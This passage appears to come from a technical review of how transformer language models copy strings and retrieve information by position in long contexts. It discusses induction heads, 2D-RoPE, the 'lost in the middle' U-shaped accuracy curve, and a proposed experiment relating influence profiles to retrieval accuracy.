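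The training strings had 512 tokens, and on average about 80 per cent of their instructions were "ignore". Liu and colleagues also tested sparse strings, with 98 per cent "ignore" instructions, and dense strings, with 10 per cent. In sparse strings the last write is often more than 100 tokens back, while in dense strings many writes are close together. Nearly all the networks made no errors on strings like those in training. On sparse and dense strings they made sporadic errors, and the error rate varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. Because the bits are random, an outdated write holds the right bit half the time, so about half of the cases in which a network reads the wrong write are not counted as errors.

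An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a memory after each token, made no errors in 100 runs, with a twentieth of the training steps. It can overwrite the old bit at every write, so it never later has to select one of several writes.

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to look for ways to reduce these errors. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data helped by far the most, and 6 of 25 such runs had no detectable errors. This suggests that the main difficulty is generalising to unfamiliar strings. Penalties that force heads to concentrate their attention reduced errors by up to a factor of ten, but some heads then concentrated on the wrong write instruction.

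In one example, a head focused on an initial write instead of the latest one. Liu and colleagues think the likely cause is the causal mask, which overemphasises early positions. The mask can't have done this by giving early tokens more paths through the network, because this network had only one layer and so each token had a single path. It could still have favoured the first write through training, since more positions can attend to that write than to any later one. But one example isn't enough to show that early writes attract attention more often than other outdated writes.

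### Left and right in pretrained models

Veitsman and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on strings of letters and digits separated by spaces, so that each letter or digit became one token. They used 1,500 strings at each length from 10 to 50, repeated this with three random seeds, and tried 20 prompt formats with up to five worked examples. Related tasks used the same strings, so the left and right versions, for example, differed only in which answer was correct.

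Just as models did better with the right neighbour than the left, they copied more easily forwards than backwards. The gap was smaller in larger and instruction-tuned models but did not disappear. It also remained when the prompt contained only examples, so the words "left" and "right" can't be the cause.

The models' trouble with first occurrences departed from the theory, and so did their nearly perfect forward copying of strings with repeated tokens, a task that has no C-RASP program. Neither result refutes the theory, which concerns models trained on a task and then tested on longer inputs. These models had to infer the task from the prompt, and 50 tokens is a short string. Retrieval accuracy also depended heavily on the prompt. A mathematical definition with an explained example worked best, and examples alone usually did worst, so some of the failures may come from inferring the wrong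 task.

The difference between forward and backward copying also appeared in a more practical test with git, a system for tracking changes to software. Llama models reproduced a list of 10 to 25 changes almost perfectly in the given order but less accurately in reverse. Qwen models got at most 10 per cent right even with five changes, so Veitsman and colleagues left them out of the comparison.

The left–right gap may help explain why Gemini 1.5 misread the last digit of a string. The first digit is the right neighbour of the colon that introduces the string, while the last digit is the left neighbour of whatever follows. This can't be the whole explanation, because reading a neighbour should not become harder as the string grows. A direct test could hold position fixed by placing one digit between two unique markers and asking for it once as the right neighbour of the first marker and once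 as the left neighbour of the second.

### Fine-tuning and ablation

Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 1.5B on each task separately, training on strings of up to 100 tokens and testing on strings of 101 to 200. They report only runs in which the training loss fell to zero. Accuracy on the longer strings stayed perfect for all six tasks with a C-RASP program and dropped for all four without one. The difference between left and right largely disappeared, so it must come mostly from pretraining, not the architecture. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases in their original order, so predicting the next token rewards induction more than anti-induction.

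The comparison between first and last occurrences is harder to interpret. In the longer test strings, every occurrence of the query token was in the first half. This prevents a model from succeeding by simply favouring recent tokens, but it changes the last-occurrence task more than the first-occurrence task. When a random string contains several query tokens, the first is usually in the first half anyway, while the last usually is not. Part of the drop for last occurrences may therefore come from their unfamiliar position.

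Small models trained from scratch on strings of up to 50 tokens showed the same division between tasks, whether they used absolute encodings or RoPE. RoPE models trained directly to copy strings of unique tokens did not generalise perfectly, so Veitsman and colleagues instead applied a retrieval model repeatedly, once for each copied token.

Researchers tested whether the two circuits matter by identifying induction and anti-induction heads from their attention patterns and disabling each group separately. Without induction heads, forward copying of unique tokens failed, while backward copying was almost unaffected. Disabling the anti-induction heads instead made backward copying fail and had almost no effect on forward copying. In the fine-tuned models, disabling the relevant heads reduced accuracy to zero. Fine-tuning on backward copying made the anti-induction heads stronger.

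These experiments show that each group of heads is necessary for copying in one direction. They are weaker evidence that an imbalance between the groups causes the left–right gap, because fine-tuning changes the rest of the network too. A more direct test would be to strengthen only the anti-induction heads of a pretrained model and check whether the gap closes.

### Errors in long copies

The models copied strings with repeated tokens well up to 50 tokens, so Veitsman and colleagues tested text of about 500 tokens. They generated 1,500 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a Latin-like filler text, and shuffled and repeated words and sentences. The models made errors in the filler text, although they had copied passages of the same length from recent research papers without mistakes. In one case, the original ended with "tempora magnam." but the model wrote "tempora magnam velit neque" and added another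 sentence before returning to the correct ending. Earlier in the paragraph, "velit" had followed "magnam".

Nearly all such errors began at an ambiguous token, one followed by different tokens in different parts of the paragraph. An induction head should produce this pattern when it has several matches. For the Llama models, about 32 of the 72 distinct tokens in a typical paragraph were ambiguous. These tokens probably fill a larger share of the 500 positions, since each must occur at least twice, so random errors would often begin at them too. The pattern may therefore exceed chance by less than the count of distinct tokens suggests. Veitsman and colleagues found no other pattern in the errors, so the results don't show whether the models tend to jump to early or late matches.

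Wen and colleagues also found copying errors in frontier models. In June 2026 they tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus on strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols of two types. They also asked the models to rewrite 200 to 500 simulated measurements, which repeated every 2 to 10 values, as a Python list. All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50 per cent. The researchers disabled reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to a low level for Gemini.

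In a further experiment with three of the models, Wen and colleagues kept the length at 1,000 letters and varied only the amount of repetition. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 letters and then flipped each letter with a probability of 2 to 25 per cent. On average, between 32 and 92 per cent of four-letter blocks stayed intact, depending on the flip rate. Accuracy fell as more blocks stayed intact, so repetition makes copying harder even when length is constant.

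### Copying by position or by local context

Wen and colleagues distinguish two ways to copy a string. A position-based algorithm determines which position it has to write, say the 40th, and retrieves the 40th symbol of the input. A context-based algorithm takes the last few symbols it has written, finds the same sequence in the input, and copies what follows, much as an induction head does.

Context-based copying can fail on a string of 299 ones followed by a 0. The sequence 111 occurs 297 times, and only the last occurrence is followed by the 0. A head that spread its attention evenly over these matches would give the 0 a weight of about a third of one per cent, so the model would keep writing ones. If the 0 comes first, the same algorithm copies it easily, because the marker that introduces the string occurs only once. Local matching can therefore favour a digit that differs from the rest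 when it is at the start rather than the end, without any general preference for early tokens. This applies to copying whole strings, and a request for one digit may not involve the same steps.

Position-based copying is difficult for standard positional encodings because the distance to the right symbol depends on the length of the string. Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer with an encoding such as RoPE or ALiBi can copy every binary string of up to five symbols. Two layers with RoPE are enough, but the parameters have to grow with the maximum length. Real models have many layers, so in principle they could copy by position, at least up to some length. C-RASP programs face a similar limit because each has a fixed number of counts. A count over 300 tokens takes about nine bits, while an arbitrary string of 300 binary digits contains 300 bits.

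Wen and colleagues trained small models on strings of up to 100 symbols. Models trained only on evenly mixed random strings copied those perfectly but did poorly on strings dominated by one symbol. Training on strings with unequal symbol proportions fixed this up to the training length, but no standard encoding generalised reliably to longer strings.

In a two-layer RoPE model, some attention went to the markers around the input, which can provide positional information, and some followed patterns typical of local matching. When copying failed, the last layer also attended to wrong symbols at regular intervals near the right one. The researchers conclude that the model mixes the two algorithms. This conclusion fits the effects of length and repetition, but attention maps from a few examples don't show which patterns caused the errors. An ablation like Veitsman and colleagues' would be a stronger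 test.

### Text in two dimensions

Wen and colleagues treat text as a grid to make position-based copying easier. Their encoding, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row number and a column number. Each line break starts a new row and resets the column to zero. The encoding then rotates half of each query and key according to the row and the other half according to the column.

Suppose one line contains "Input :" followed by a string of digits, and the next line contains "Output :" followed by the copy. To write the first digit, the model has to look back from the second colon to the first digit of the input. With ordinary positions, that digit is 6 tokens back for a 4-digit string and 302 tokens back for a 300-digit string. In the grid, the digit to copy is always one row up and one column to the right, for every digit of every string. A single attention layer can learn this fixed step without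 matching content. One-layer models with 2D-RoPE copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times their training length.

Wen and colleagues also pretrained language models with 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters on web text and fine-tuned them to copy strings with unequal proportions of two symbols. The table shows the percentage of strings that the largest models copied exactly. Fine-tuning used only strings of the shortest length.

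| Length | RoPE | 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1K | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 2K | 26.8 | 100.0 |
| 4K | 0.0 | 92.0 |
| 8K | 0.0 | 61.8 |

The two models had similar average scores on common-sense benchmarks, 45.9 for RoPE and 46.8 for 2D-RoPE. It is less certain how well the benefit carries over to other types of string. On strings with a nested repeating structure, the 2D-RoPE model scores 87.3 per cent at 8K in the paper's main table but 1.8 per cent in the appendix, for the same model and training settings. In the appendix, 2D-RoPE still outperforms RoPE at every length, scoring 66.0 per cent to RoPE's 15.5 per cent at 1K, for example.

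Qwen3-8B, a much larger model with ordinary RoPE, still failed after the same fine-tuning on copying. 2D-RoPE, however, depends on line breaks and lost its advantage when another symbol separated the input from the copy. Auto-2D-RoPE, a variant that learns where rows begin, still generalised to longer strings in that test.

The grid lines up rows at their beginnings, which helps forward copying. It offers no fixed step for backward copying, because the column difference changes by two with every token. The last item of a line also has no fixed column, since its position depends on the line's length. A model could still find that item by looking just left of the line break, but pretrained models are worse at this kind of leftward retrieval.

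## Where in a long context do models retrieve best, and does influence predict it?

Language models often retrieve best from the two ends of a long prompt. Which end is better depends on the model and on how much of its context window (the longest input it accepts) the prompt fills. In the best-known tests, from 2023, accuracy was up to 14 percentage points higher at the first position than at the last in some models, and slightly lower in others. In later tests with longer prompts, accuracy was mostly higher at the last position. Influence often follows a similar U-shaped pattern across positions, but none of the studies discussed here measures influence and retrieval accuracy on the same prompts.

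### The U-shaped curve of 2023

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested models on 2,655 real search queries that a Wikipedia paragraph answers. Each prompt contained one query and 10, 20 or 30 passages of up to 100 tokens, only one of which held the answer. The others were the passages without the answer that a search system rated most relevant. The researchers varied the position of the answer passage and counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer. The table shows the percentage of correct responses for each position tested with 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens.

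| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scores 12.6 points higher when the relevant passage comes first than when it comes last, and LongChat scores 13.6 points higher. Claude-1.3 shows no difference, and MPT scores 2.6 points higher when the passage comes last. Each figure has a standard error of about one point. GPT-3.5-Turbo loses 18.6 points as the passage moves from first to fifth but only 3.4 more by the tenth, so most of its advantage at the start is gone by the fifth passage. LongChat does no better with the passage at the very end than in the middle.

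GPT-3.5-Turbo can answer some of these queries from memory. It answered 56.1 per cent correctly without any passages and 88.3 per cent when given only the right one, a gain of 32.2 percentage points. The model achieved 61 per cent of that gain when the right passage came first and 22 per cent when it came last. When the right passage came tenth, the model did slightly worse than with no passages.

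Search results usually list the best match first, so models may have learned to favor passages near the top. To test this, Liu and colleagues shuffled the other passages and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the passage with the answer came first and rose slightly when it came in the middle or at the end, but the U shape remained.

A second task used random identifiers, so the model could not rely on memorized facts or meaning. The prompt listed 75, 140 or 300 pairs of identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position. The version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window fell to 45.6 per cent at its worst position with 300 pairs, but it got every answer right when the prompt gave the identifier before the list as well as after it. The model could therefore retrieve pairs from the middle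 of the prompt, but it made errors when the identifier came only after the list. The same change had little effect on how accuracy varied with position for Wikipedia passages, perhaps because matching a question to a passage is harder than matching two identical strings.

### When late positions win

*Counting-Stars* (2024), a test in which a model collects numbers scattered through a long text, could not strongly confirm that errors concentrate in the middle. However, it spreads several pieces of evidence evenly across the input, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one position.

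Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suggest that the studies disagree because their prompts fill different shares of the model's context window. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They placed a short text, such as a comparison of three people's ages, at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant material, and varied the prompt's length from 6 to 100 per cent of the model's window. They used four datasets of 100 examples each. The questions had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

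When the prompt filled up to about half of the context window, the models were most accurate if the relevant text was near the beginning or end. On longer prompts, accuracy stayed stable at the end but dropped at the beginning, to the level of the middle or below it. With a full window, Llama-3-70B answered reasoning questions most accurately when the relevant text came last and least accurately when it came first. The other models shifted in the same direction, and the direction was similar across datasets. Veseli and colleagues plot the accuracies without tabulating them, so the size of the late advantage is uncertain.

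The share of the window that a prompt fills seems to matter more than its number of tokens. A prompt of 8,000 tokens fills Llama-3-70B's window but only 6 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, which holds 128,000. At that length, Llama-3-70B has lost its advantage for information near the start of the prompt, and Llama-3.1-70B has not. The two models have the same size and causal mask, but they differ in training and perhaps in how they scale their positional encoding. Veseli and colleagues suspect that models see short texts more often in training, or that short texts themselves favour the two ends.

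They also paired each reasoning question with one that asked for a fact stated in the text. When Llama-3.1-70B got the fact right, it answered 76 per cent of the reasoning questions correctly, against 42 per cent when it got the fact wrong. Its reasoning accuracy also depended much less on position when it got the fact right. This suggests that position mainly affects how well the model finds information, although a model can also get a yes-or-no fact right by guessing.

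*HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long-context models, also found that models generally retrieve best from the end of long inputs. It placed the target at six evenly spaced depths in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, using both lists of key-value pairs and factual questions. Some models, such as Llama-3, still favoured the beginning, but on long inputs retrieval was often better from the middle than from the start. The transcript searches in *TimeStampEval* are an exception, since models did worst there when the target was in the last third.

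*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked the perplexity of the correct answer (lower is better) as the base model Hunyuan-A13B was trained further to handle long texts. On prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, perplexity was especially high when the answer lay 30 to 80 per cent of the way through. The gap between these middle positions and the rest of the prompt shrank considerably with more training. The model's architecture stayed the same throughout, so architecture alone can't have determined the size of the gap.

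### Does training teach the curve?

In *Lost in the Middle*, a later paper with the same main title, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) propose that models develop the curve by adapting to what training requires. Some tasks need information from anywhere in the text and others mainly need recent information. A model that learns both may come to favour the two ends.

The researchers tested this idea with two tasks from research on human memory. In free recall, the model reads a list of 64 nouns and must repeat all of them in any order. In running span, it must repeat only the last one to seven nouns. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from scratch on 100,000 lists, on each task separately and on both together.

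- After free recall alone, accuracy was nearly perfect at every position, but the models tended to begin with the first item.
- After running span alone, the models favoured the most recent items.
- After training on both, the GPT-2 models recalled the beginning and end of the full list better than the middle. Llama stayed almost perfect, though it now began its answers from either end.

The requirements of the combined task explain only the right side of this curve. If every length from one to seven is equally likely, each trial requires the last item twice, the seventh from the end 1.14 times on average, and every earlier item once. The first item is required no more often than the thirtieth, so the advantage at the beginning must have another cause.

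The tendency to begin with the first item is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a tiny preference could produce it. The training targets were in shuffled order, so each of the 64 items should have had about a 1.6 per cent chance of coming first. A model that always outputs its most probable token would start with the first item every time if it gave that item a probability of 1.7 per cent and all the others slightly less.

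Salvatore and colleagues attribute the early preference to processing in one direction, and they trained two other kinds of network on free recall to check. A recurrent network, which reads the list item by item, recalled the beginning best and usually started there. T5, whose encoder lets every item attend to every other, showed no such preference, though it differs from GPT-2 in more than its mask. The recurrent network has no attention, so information from the first item has to pass through every later step along a single chain, and a large number of routes can't explain the early advantage.

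Attention sinks may also contribute to the early preference. When the researchers disrupted whole attention layers in which the first token received more than 0.8 of a head's attention, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve and recalled the full list less well, though their running span hardly suffered. Disrupting attention to other positions did only local damage, which suggests that the first token has a special role. But a whole layer does more than maintain a sink, and running span may have held up because remembering up to seven recent items requires fewer layers.

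Besides recall in any order, the pattern also appeared in a task where the models saw a list of symbols, then a short piece of it, and had to continue that piece. Accuracy was close to its maximum when the pieces were drawn either from anywhere in the list or mostly from near the end. Mixing these two ways of choosing pieces again produced a U shape, which was pronounced in the GPT-2 models and small in Llama.

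### Training against architecture

Full-sized models also provide evidence that training matters. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the dip to training data from which models rarely learn that any position may hold the answer. Its remedy, FILM-7B, is Mistral-7B fine-tuned on synthetic questions about segments of roughly 128 tokens within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Some questions required combining two or more segments. FILM-7B largely overcame the loss of information in the middle, even though it kept the mask and the residual paths.

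The causal mask is not necessary for a U-shaped curve either. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on data whose answers were always first or last, and those with a positional encoding learned to favour both ends even without a mask. Flan-UL2, a Google model with a bidirectional encoder, is a less artificial example. In tests by Liu and colleagues, its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points across positions on prompts within its training length of 2,048 tokens, but on longer prompts it did worse when the answer was in the middle.

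Training data do not fully explain where models retrieve best. Wu and colleagues trained models on evenly distributed answers, which did not reward a preference for early positions, yet the models developed one, and it grew with the number of layers. Preferences also varied with model size in Llama-2, where the 7B version favoured only the end of the passage list and the 13B and 70B versions favoured both ends. The larger versions are also deeper, so this fits the prediction that depth moves influence towards the start, but they may just be better at using distant text. Salvatore and colleagues cite the Llama-2 study, along with work by Guo and Vosoughi on serial position effects, for the claim that more complex models have a weaker U shape. But in Llama-2, the U shape appeared only in the larger models.

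The most plausible account combines the two explanations, in that reading in one direction makes a preference for early tokens easy to acquire, and training determines how much of it remains in the model's answers. The training explanation still lacks a measurement of how often ordinary pretraining text requires a model to retrieve something from the beginning, middle or end. Salvatore and colleagues built the two demands into their tasks but did not measure this in web text.

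The shift near the window limit is also hard to explain by architecture alone. In Chowdhury's formula for untrained networks, the profile for long prompts depends on how far through the prompt a token is, not on the number of tokens. The formula therefore predicts no change when a prompt grows from a quarter of the window to all of it. Training on mostly shorter texts could produce the shift, because the model would have had little training on retrieving information from so far back.

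### Does influence predict accuracy?

Neither Herasimchyk and colleagues nor Chowdhury claims to predict retrieval accuracy from influence. Chowdhury measured gradients on documents from Natural Questions, which also supplied the queries for the 2023 experiment, but the measurements did not test retrieval.

MPT-30B is one of a few models that appear in both kinds of study. Judging by the distance from the attention-only rollout, its measured influence lies on average about 61 per cent of the way through a prompt. The fine-tuned version, MPT-30B-Instruct, was 2.6 points more accurate with the right passage last than with it first. Both measurements lean towards the end, but the influence profile comes from 256-token pieces of web text and the accuracy from prompts of about 3,000 tokens, so this agreement could easily be a coincidence.

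Qwen2.5-32B is a better model for testing whether influence determines accuracy. Its average influence lies about 59 per cent of the way through short prompts, and it was among the models whose accuracy shifted most clearly towards the end as the window filled up. If influence determines accuracy, early tokens should have less influence once a prompt fills more than half of the window. The existing influence measurements stop at 2,048 tokens, about 6 per cent of this model's window.

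An intervention on attention provides more direct evidence, though attention is not the same as influence. Chowdhury reports that Hsieh and colleagues (2024) found a U-shaped attention pattern regardless of the text's relevance. When they subtracted this positional component, the models made better use of the middle of the context. Positional preferences in attention can therefore reduce accuracy, at least in those models. The result does not show whether an influence profile would have predicted where accuracy was low.

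### An experiment that would settle it

On each test prompt, the answer's influence is tied to accuracy almost by definition, so measuring it there would not be enough. Suppose a list pairs a key with "red" in one version of a prompt and with "blue" in another. A model that answers both correctly must have a positive margin for "red" over "blue" on the first and a negative one on the second, so swapping the value has a large effect on the margin. If the model ignores the value, the swap has no effect, and at least one answer must be wrong.

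The following experiment could use open models to test whether a profile from ordinary text predicts accuracy on a separate retrieval task.

1. Choose several models, including some that retrieve better from early positions and some that retrieve better from late ones.
2. Measure each model's average influence profile on ordinary text at several lengths, from 6 to 100 per cent of its window.
3. Write 500 lists of random key-value pairs for each length, with single-token values, and rotate every list so that the target appears at 20 evenly spaced positions. Put the question after the list each time.
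4. Record accuracy and the margin of the correct value over its strongest rival. The margin can reveal differences between positions even when the model answers nearly every prompt correctly.
5. Compare the two profiles within each model, and check whether models with more influence at the end also retrieve better from there.

With 500 lists, the standard error at each position is at most 2.2 percentage points. Using the same lists at every position makes comparisons between positions more precise. The pairs are random so that the model can't answer from memory. Each key should occur only once, because choosing between repeated keys is a different problem.

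A correlation between the two curves would still be weak evidence that influence limits retrieval, because any two U-shaped curves correlate, even if one comes from the causal mask and the other from the training data. The experiment therefore needs to change influence and measure retrieval accuracy. Multiplying the attention outputs by 0.8 or 1.2, as Herasimchyk and colleagues did, shifts influence between the two ends. If influence limits retrieval, weaker attention should reduce accuracy at the start relative to the end, and stronger attention should do the opposite. Either change may lower accuracy everywhere, so the experiment has to compare positions.

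To test the reverse direction, a researcher could fine-tune a model on retrieval from all positions, as with FILM-7B, and then remeasure its influence profile on ordinary text. If accuracy became flat across positions while the profile kept its U shape, the profile on ordinary text would not be what limits retrieval. If both became flat, they would at least share a cause, and rescaling the fine-tuned model's attention outputs could show whether accuracy still follows influence.
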